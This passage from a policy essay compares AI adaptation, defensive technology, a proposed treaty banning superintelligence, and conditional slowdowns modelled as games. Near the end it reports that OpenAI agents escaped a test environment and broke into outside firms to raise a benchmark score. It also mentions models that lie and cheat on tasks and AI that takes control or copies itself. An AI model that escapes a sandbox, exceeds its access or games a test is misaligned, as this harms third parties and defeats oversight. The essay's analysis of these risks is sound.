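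Advocates of adaptation give several reasons for not relying on control of the AI itself. The computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3. A rule covering everyone who can build a model of a given ability would therefore apply to more and more people, eventually perhaps including private citizens. Anyone who has a model's weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Restrictions also block good uses, since removing a model's knowledge of virology makes it less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

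The framework divides the route to harm into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Criminals who use AI to break into a hospital's computers, for example, need two skills. One is finding a flaw in the software, such as a place where a program accepts more data than it has room for and overwrites other parts of its memory. The other is writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner never intended. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes these skills in discussing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model.

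| Step | What happens | What could interrupt it | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that has both skills | The company decides not to, or trains the model to refuse such requests | Control of the capability |
| Diffusion | Criminals get hold of the model | The company gives it to selected users first and cuts off those who misuse it | Control of the capability |
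| Use | They point it at the hospital's record system | Police forces cooperate across borders, so criminals expect to be caught | Avoidance |
| Initial harm | The exploit works and they lock the records | The supplier has already used AI to find and repair the flaw | Defence |
| Impact | Doctors cancel operations and patients die | Staff switch to backup systems and follow a rehearsed recovery plan | Remedy |

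The effects of the last three kinds of measure multiply. Suppose that criminals attack a country's hospitals 1,000 times a year, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs $5 million. The yearly damage is $500 million. If policing cuts the number of attacks by a fifth, repairs halve the success rate and backups halve the cost, the damage falls to $100 million. But if AI then allows ten times as many attacks, the damage rises to $1 billion, twice the original figure. The defences therefore have to keep improving for as long as the attackers do. Averaging the damage this way only makes sense if the country can absorb each attack and carry on.

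Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep spotting new threats, choosing responses and putting them into practice. They warn that this can be slow, citing the decades it took to act on the known dangers of smoking. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) builds on their work with a way to assess how vulnerable a society is to advanced AI and how well it could cope.

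### Resilience in place of nonproliferation

Nonproliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear policy, means keeping dangerous AI away from people who would misuse it. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement such controls. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They make resilience their overarching approach to catastrophic risks and argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters worse.

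The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view that AI would change the economy slowly, but thought AI's unpredictable dangers still justified extraordinary government action. They replied in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They concede that slow economic change offers no protection against misuse, because criminals, unlike companies, don't have to reorganise before using a new tool. Their argument about misuse depends on whether new tools help attackers or defenders more.

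Supporters of adaptation point to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems. The internet was less secure in its early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Fuzzers are encouraging evidence, but mainly about finding flaws. An attacker still needed the skill to turn a flaw into a break-in, and a model that can do both removes an obstacle that used to protect hospitals with outdated software.

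Kapoor and Narayanan also think that nonproliferation would become steadily more intrusive. To make it work, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable ones, and might end up licensing releases. The policy would depend on a single point of control, so it would fail if someone found a much cheaper way to train models. A country that had neglected its defences would then suffer more.

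They acknowledge that governments have done so little because resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. But this also weakens their case. If a government can't organise the protection of its hospitals, the same difficulties that make adaptation politically unattractive may also make it fail.

### Adaptation buffers

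Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. That seems too strong for frontier models, since training them takes enormous numbers of traceable chips. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed capability. The frontier is whichever systems are the most advanced at the time, and training those will probably continue to require huge clusters. A fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, may be very expensive when it first appears but soon gets cheaper.

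Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks permanent controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise have to cover more and more people.

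Toner proposes using the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They could train the people who run power grids, build the newest models into security software and plan for recovery. They could also screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment to defend against engineered diseases. Toner stresses that she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these only as examples.

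Suppose that a model able to break into power grids appears in January, and an open-weight model can do the same by October. Grid operators have nine months to prepare. If tests had shown the previous July that the capability was coming, they could have started six months sooner. If developers had also held back the open-weight model for three months, the operators would have had eighteen months in all. That is enough time to update a web browser, but perhaps not to replace the control equipment in hundreds of power stations.

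Toner wrote that open models followed "months or years" later. The overall gap is now about three months, though it could be longer or shorter for a particular skill. Work on defences that take years to install would have to start well before the buffer begins.

### Building defensive technology first

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls for faster work on technologies that help defenders more than attackers, provided that these technologies don't concentrate power. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", because stopping every attacker requires a central authority with enormous powers, and that authority could also become a threat.

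One of his proposals is to hold owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. If criminals used a hospital's computers to attack a power grid, the hospital would owe damages, so it would have a reason to secure the computers beforehand. The threat of liability would be weaker against an owner who couldn't pay.

Buterin argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that defence will eventually win in cybersecurity, because developers can run the same flaw-finding AI as attackers, and can do so before they release their code. He admits that he is more optimistic than most experts. His argument is strongest for new software, and much old software will remain in use for years.

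*AI 2027*, the scenario Buterin was answering, describes a superintelligent AI that kills most of humanity with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, very early warning of infection by a factor of 3 and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to a factor of 18. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, so an eighteenfold cut would bring the number down to one or less, and outbreaks would stop growing. Measles would still spread in that population after a tenfold cut, the bottom of his overall range. Multiplying the estimates assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as alone.

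Buterin recognises that none of this helps if one AI controls the police, hacks every defence or persuades people not to defend themselves. He therefore wants other people's systems to stay fairly close behind the leader. This is in tension with Toner's proposal, because her buffer gives defenders more time when dangerous capabilities spread slowly, and slow spread could leave one developer far ahead, which is what worries Buterin. Giving trusted defenders early access might satisfy both, but somebody would have to choose the defenders.

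### Why inevitability is not enough

Kurzweil went almost directly from the claim that nobody could stop these technologies to the conclusion that society should build defences. The full argument needs more steps:

1. Somebody will develop the capability, whatever governments do.
2. Society can survive the consequences, including any that arrive before the defences are ready.
3. People can build good enough defences in time.
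4. So society should put its effort into defences.

Without the second and third premises, the first could equally support delay. If an AI were certain to do irreparable harm and no defence could work, people would still have good reason to want it to arrive in 2040 rather than 2030. Joy rejected the third premise when he argued that nobody could build the shields in time. Kurzweil himself called it "quite clearly a race", which implies that the shields could come too late.

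Whether the premises hold depends on the threat. A country can survive many cyberattacks on hospitals and learn from each one, but even there the third premise is less certain. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that new AI may help attackers more than defenders, who have to protect everything while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that AI is finding flaws faster while repairs lag behind. In June 2026 the heads of the US, UK, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies urged organisations to act within months rather than years.

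An AI that takes control from people is harder to adapt to. Toner excludes it from her argument because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. She also doubts that adaptation would work if several new threats arrived within a few years. Bernardi and colleagues do apply their framework to loss of control, proposing measures such as human approval of important decisions. Those measures have to work while people can still enforce them.

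The case for adaptation doesn't strictly depend on the first premise either. A government that could suppress a capability might still decide that the surveillance required would be worse than the harm the capability would cause. Much of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is of this kind and would still hold if nonproliferation proved feasible.

### Who would also accept delay

People can believe that superintelligence is inevitable and still want to delay it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a plan from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. The group's researchers think that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready.

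Buterin also accepts both. He thinks superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. His 2023 essay on defensive technology had no specific plan for slowing AI down, and critics objected that there might not be time to build the defences. In January 2025 he responded by proposing a "soft pause", which would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures every week from major international bodies. The signatures would be valid for all such chips or none, so a government could not quietly exempt its army.

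He calls this a temporary stopgap, since he expects that within about five years a laptop will do what once took a supercomputer. Algorithmic progress would also erode the pause's effect. If the computing power needed for a given result fell threefold each year, a tenfold reduction in available computing power would be offset in about two years and a hundredfold reduction in a little over four. Progress might be slower during the pause, because researchers also need computers for their experiments. Such a pause is most useful if people use it to build defences.

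Others accept only limited measures to slow the spread of AI capabilities. To lengthen the buffer for adaptation, Toner supports short delays, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing new models in stages. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that controlling access to leading models may "buy time for defensive adaptation". Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access could help in the short run, and see some value in voluntary testing before release if it gives defenders time, but they reject any attempt to permanently prevent a capability from spreading.

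Kurzweil came closest to rejecting delay outright. In 2000 he wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. He made narrow exceptions for particular designs, but not for the pace of research. More recent critics mostly object that delay crowds out other work. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that keeping advanced models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. Ji and Lohn, who study AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, call blocking individual models a quick fix. They want the US government to measure how exposed the country is, test how its systems perform under attack and shorten the time they take to recover.

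## The argument for a ban or an indefinite pause

People who want to stop AI development often agree that adaptation is the right response to most dangerous technologies, but they think superintelligence is an exception. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present the text of a treaty to prevent it. They argue that superintelligence could do permanent harm, that governments can still prevent it because training takes large facilities, and that prevention gets harder the longer governments wait.

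### Why advocates expect adaptation to fail

Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, cyberattacks and even new biological weapons. But if a superintelligence took control, nobody could correct the mistake. They doubt that developers can rule this out. Engineers don't write an AI's goals line by line, and no one can tell from its weights how it will act in a new situation. Companies have tried to stop their models from lying to users and cheating on tasks, but the models still do both. It would be rash to expect the same companies to succeed on the first attempt with a system smarter than they are.

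In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 per cent risk is far too high, because the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely.

These probabilities are opinions, and a high one justifies a ban only if the ban would lower it. Suppose a treaty would cut the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, with some risk remaining because somebody might cheat. The treaty would then be enormously valuable. But if it mainly shifted the work to less careful secret programmes, the chance might stay at 10 per cent or rise. Advocates therefore have to show that a halt could be sustained.

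They also answer the case for defences by arguing that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to carry out and nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may first have a period when they can use AI to break into power grids that nobody has secured yet. Scher and colleagues consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. They give no calculation for this, and Buterin's estimates for airborne disease suggest that one of the worst threats might be manageable. But neither Buterin nor Toner claims that defences would work against an AI that had already taken control.

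### The limits on training

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every state. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only when all its members agree. A technical body would run inspections, and its director could change the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

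The limits depend on how much compute a training run uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer hands over its code and data beforehand, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs written consent from both US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, though the technical body may make exceptions, for example for self-driving cars or medicine |
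| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |

The ban starts at a hundredth of the compute threshold in President Biden's revoked executive order, or about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. Under the ban, people could keep using those models but could not improve them much.

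Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute went into it. They limit compute instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the limit low because methods will probably improve before any treaty takes effect, which would make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable than one trained with the same amount today.

### The round-up of chips

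A limit on training is useful only if inspectors can find the chips. The draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them into declared buildings under constant monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips, but would still own them and could use them remotely to run existing models. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

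New chips would be monitored from the factory onwards. Members would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement, so a country that wanted AI chips would have a reason to join.

An appendix sets out when authorities should have found clusters of each size, and how long each would take to complete a training run:

| Cluster (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Found by |
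|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | Never |

At most sizes, authorities would find a cluster shortly before it could finish a banned run. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish one within hours, but intelligence agencies probably already know where such a large cluster is. The smallest clusters are a weakness. Scher and colleagues expect that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and their timetable allows two years for clusters that the treaty text gives states 120 days to declare.

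### The limits on research

The chip rules would not last long if methods kept improving. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell by two-thirds each year, inspectors who began by tracking clusters of 16 chips would have to track clusters of five after one year, pairs after two, and single chips after three. Eventually they would have to track home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

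Steady progress would at least give inspectors some warning, but a sudden advance might not. The Transformer alone reduced the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

One response is to keep lowering the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests doing so whenever a model matches an earlier one on a broad set of tests using less compute. But by then somebody has discovered the more efficient method, and others may be able to copy it.

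The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of training across many scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must ban. Members could not fund, teach or publish anything in the banned category. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, could continue.

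To enforce the rules, officials would interview people who used to do the restricted research and track where they work. Auditors could work inside high-risk organisations, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. A large state could track several thousand people, but tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge of AI, and someone outside the tracked group might make a discovery the rules were meant to prevent.

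Byrnes expects somebody to find the brain's learning rules, and an outsider who did so would be the hardest case for the treaty. The draft leaves room to restrict brain-inspired AI and connectomics later if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence, but its limits on compute would do little to stop such a person. On Carlsmith's middle value, twenty years of a brain's learning takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, which the treaty would let anyone keep outside the monitored buildings, could do that in about fourteen months. The run would be illegal without approval, but inspectors would have no routine way to notice it. On Byrnes's lowest figure, it would take about ten hours and need no approval. In that case only the limits on research could help, and Scher and colleagues concede that such a project might involve just a few people with ordinary hardware.

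Byrnes could not imagine a government treating papers on toy models as nuclear secrets. Scher and colleagues propose something close to that. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it. American courts have never settled whether the rule is constitutional when it applies to private citizens.

AI that does research is a more immediate problem. The draft lets people keep running existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That was harder to believe a year later, when Claude was leading part of Anthropic's research. Officials can interview a researcher, but a model in a permitted data centre could be doing the same work. Barnett and colleagues suggested that developers prohibit such research in the documents that specify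 how their models should behave. That might restrain a company's own model, but users could often remove the prohibition from an open-weight one.

### Enforcement and duration

A country outside the agreement would face trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans if it tried to build superintelligence. If those failed, any member with credible evidence could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards.

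A country that never signed has made no such promise and might treat an attack as an act of war. Scher and colleagues call force a last resort and cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A threat to attack a nuclear-armed state would be much less believable, unless the attackers feared superintelligence more than nuclear war.

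Enforcement between the two leading members, the United States and China, also has a gap. Either could veto an urgent inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory, because the current text requires the whole Executive Council to agree. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services, the inspectors already at declared sites, and whistleblowers.

The agreement has no end date. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could then face the same Protective Actions as any other non-member. Scher and colleagues recognise that these terms might not hold, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions.

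Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent several years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of giving AI goals that people would accept. Experts would also have to agree that the methods work on superintelligence. Meeting both conditions could take decades. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders could always end a longer halt early. Some researchers hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment work. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI able to solve the problem might already be dangerous, and that a weaker one might not solve it.

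Other plans for a halt would be simpler. Barnett and colleagues outlined a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. States could easily check compliance because few factories can make these chips. In mid-2025, when forecasters expected the world's AI computing power to grow a hundredfold by 2030, Barnett and colleagues thought a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades. Each year of production before it began would reduce its effect, because existing chips would stay in use.

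### How governments could lose the ability to stop AI

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett, who had helped write the draft agreement, examined what could make it impossible to enforce. He described fifteen ways governments could lose the power to restrain AI, divided them into four groups and judged whether each could be undone.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
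|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | None | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | Operators learn to evade the monitoring of their chips |
| Limits on training | Methods keep improving; new approaches need far less training compute | Developers learn to train across many small sites; research limits fail | None |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one; someone releases or steals one; one operates and copies itself without human help | None | None |
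| Politics | None | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between the major powers change | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody is willing to enforce the rules |

These problems make each other worse. For example, the owner of ten thousand missing chips can do more with them as methods improve.

Barnett accepts much of the argument that AI is unstoppable. Nobody can take back a better algorithm or prove that every copy of a model is gone. He thinks control through compute would probably be infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Byrnes would agree with all of this, and he expects a training method that efficient to appear, so he concludes that people should prepare for it. Barnett concludes that governments should act before it appears, because they can't act afterwards. They disagree mainly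 about whether anyone can delay the discovery for long enough to matter, and neither has strong evidence.

The same reasoning explains why he wants to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. A few chips can run a finished model, so a government that missed the training would have to watch every small cluster able to run it for as long as a copy might exist. If the model could do AI research, its owner could also discover better methods by running it, and those methods would weaken the limits on training. Barnett therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help build a harmful successor, even if it could do little harm itself.

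His recommendations are much milder than the treaty. He wants governments to trace AI chips, keep chip production in a few countries and develop reliable ways to monitor how chips are used. He also wants them to start exchanging information with rivals and to require developers to report what their models can do. None of this would halt AI development. A government that doubts it will ever want a halt could still adopt these measures as insurance, although some, such as selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and renting them computing power instead, have drawbacks.

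Barnett admits that there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many missing chips would be too many, or how to tell when a model can drive AI research without people. He sees this uncertainty as a reason to act early. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) likewise urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

The same uncertainty means that it may already be partly too late for a halt. Claude's share of Anthropic's research suggests that some models may already meet Barnett's definition of catastrophically dangerous, if their successors prove as harmful as he fears. Open-weight models are close behind the leading ones. A halt could still prevent larger training runs, but it would also need some control over how people use existing models, the harder task that Barnett hoped to avoid.

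### From an open letter to a bill in Congress

The campaign for a halt became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the letter, including its demand that governments "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not act quickly. The leading laboratories carried on, and no government imposed a moratorium, though President Biden issued an executive order that October that only required reports.

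More than three years later, some laboratory heads have come to support part of the idea. Huo (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, reported in September that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were both urging caution. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The 2023 letter had asked all laboratories to pause for about four times as long.

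In October 2025 tens of thousands of people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The 2023 letter would have halted, for a minimum period, a kind of training that companies were about to do, whereas the statement names only the final product and sets no dates. That makes it easier to sign, but a government would still have to decide which training runs to forbid in order to prevent superintelligence. The draft treaty, published the following month, is one attempt to specify them.

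In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Under the bill, developers could have kept training AI in existing data centres.

On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI,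 endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

The bill's definition of superintelligence may be its weakest part. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would call that human-level AI, and it may already exist. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. If he was right, the bill would permanently ban a product that was already on sale. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem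 by defining superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and by relying on compute limits, which an inspector can check.

In November the magazine Reason reported that Casar had called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would directly address the main weakness of a limit on training, which is that models can help find ways around it. Congress would have to decide where ordinary help from AI ends and self-improvement begins. A ban on all help from AI would stop most current research at Anthropic, but a ban on fully autonomous research would have stopped none of the work the company measured in August.

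On 18 November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). His proposal avoids defining superintelligence. It would exempt narrow models, such as voice models and DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and would spend the pause making them more reliable and secure and helping to repair flaws in critical infrastructure, so the proposal includes a good deal of adaptation. Hendrycks said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years and "a more blunt intervention" was now needed. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

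An American law would bind only developers within reach of American authorities. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They thought the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up if the United States and China stopped together but did nothing about other countries.

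## The argument for slowing down only if rivals do the same

Many people who run or work at the leading AI companies would like development to slow, but think it is too risky for any company or country to slow alone. They favour a conditional slowdown, in which each developer or state slows only if its rivals verifiably do the same. Unlike the draft treaty for a full halt, this would let companies keep training better models, but more slowly.

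### A race between two players

A simple game shows why slowing alone is unattractive. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff, then B's, and higher numbers are better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the name to the AI companies in July 2026.

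Trust alone doesn't make slowing the better choice. Suppose A thinks B will slow with probability *p*. On average, slowing is worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Racing is worth 1 more whatever the value of *p*, even if A is certain that B will keep its word.

Suppose instead that a developer who races alone may lose control of what it builds, so racing alone is worth only 2. If B slows, A now prefers to slow too, because 3 is more than 2. If B races, A still prefers to race. Mutual slowing and mutual racing are both stable, because neither developer gains by switching alone. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. If B slows with probability *p*, racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, to A, and slowing is worth 3*p*. Slowing is worth more when *p* is above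 one half, so A should slow if it thinks B is more likely than not to slow.

In the prisoner's dilemma, verification has to make cheating pay off less than honest slowing. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, early enough for the other developer to start racing again, which gives both a payoff of 1. The expected payoff from cheating is then 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*. This is less than the payoff of 3 for honest slowing if *q* is above one third, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they miss more than half of it, as long as they catch the rest before the race is over.

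In the stag hunt, neither developer wants to cheat on a rival who is slowing, so inspectors only have to convince each that the other is slowing. A false alarm could still do a lot of damage, because a developer who wrongly believes its rival is racing will race too.

The players may also see the game differently. If B values racing alone at 4 and A values it at 2, B will race whatever A does, and A will race in response if it knows this. So one government's fear of losing control isn't enough to prevent a race. But verification good enough to deter B would also reassure A.

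### The beliefs behind the payoffs

Whether a developer is in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends heavily on how likely it thinks it is to lose control of its AI. Suppose that winning the race and keeping control is worth 4, both sides slowing down is worth 3, and losing either control or the race is worth 0. Racing while the rival slows down is then worth less than both slowing down if the chance of losing control is above 25 per cent. If losing control is worth −10, because it might kill everyone, that threshold falls to about 7 per cent. The fear of losing control does not by itself justify slowing down alone, since a rival's AI might be just as likely to escape.

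The argument also depends on how much a lead is worth. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anyone who believes this will see almost no benefit in slowing alone. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a small lead in AI models would bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. It also questions whether the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

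The blog Continuations argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so a joint slowdown would let revenue catch up and save AI companies a lot of spending. That makes a joint slowdown more valuable to them, but each would still be tempted to take its rivals' customers.

Real races also have more than two players. American companies compete with each other as well as with China, and each new developer that reaches the frontier is one more that the others must be able to trust to slow down when they do.

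### The companies' statements in 2026

In 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The previous month, Amodei had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped.

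In June Anthropic moved towards a conditional slowdown. Quartz quotes its statement that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", but the company did not promise to slow down. Jack Clark, one of its founders, compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that the proposal had strict limitations and relied on the leading laboratories to coordinate.

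On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

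The signers asked the US government to support joint work with other countries on technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time, set a limit on the pace of development, or name an event that should trigger a limit, so a person who thought a slowdown would never be needed could have signed. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to didn't want a pause, and that the companies wanted to keep the option of one.

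OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was similarly careful. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that when a reporter asked Altman whether he would discuss "deceleration" with the White House, he said he wouldn't use that word but had talked about the need to "pace" AI. He said on a podcast that a slower pace might give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", which is essentially Toner's case for an adaptation buffer.

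Pachocki went further in September, in his essay "An Alien Mind". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that he believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much ...". *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki's hope that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority, but did not say companies should wait for it.

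OpenAI had slowed down on its own that summer. It paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, and in August it said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. It released the model a few weeks later. Companies can evidently slow down alone for a short time, so the claim that they can't must be about longer periods.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

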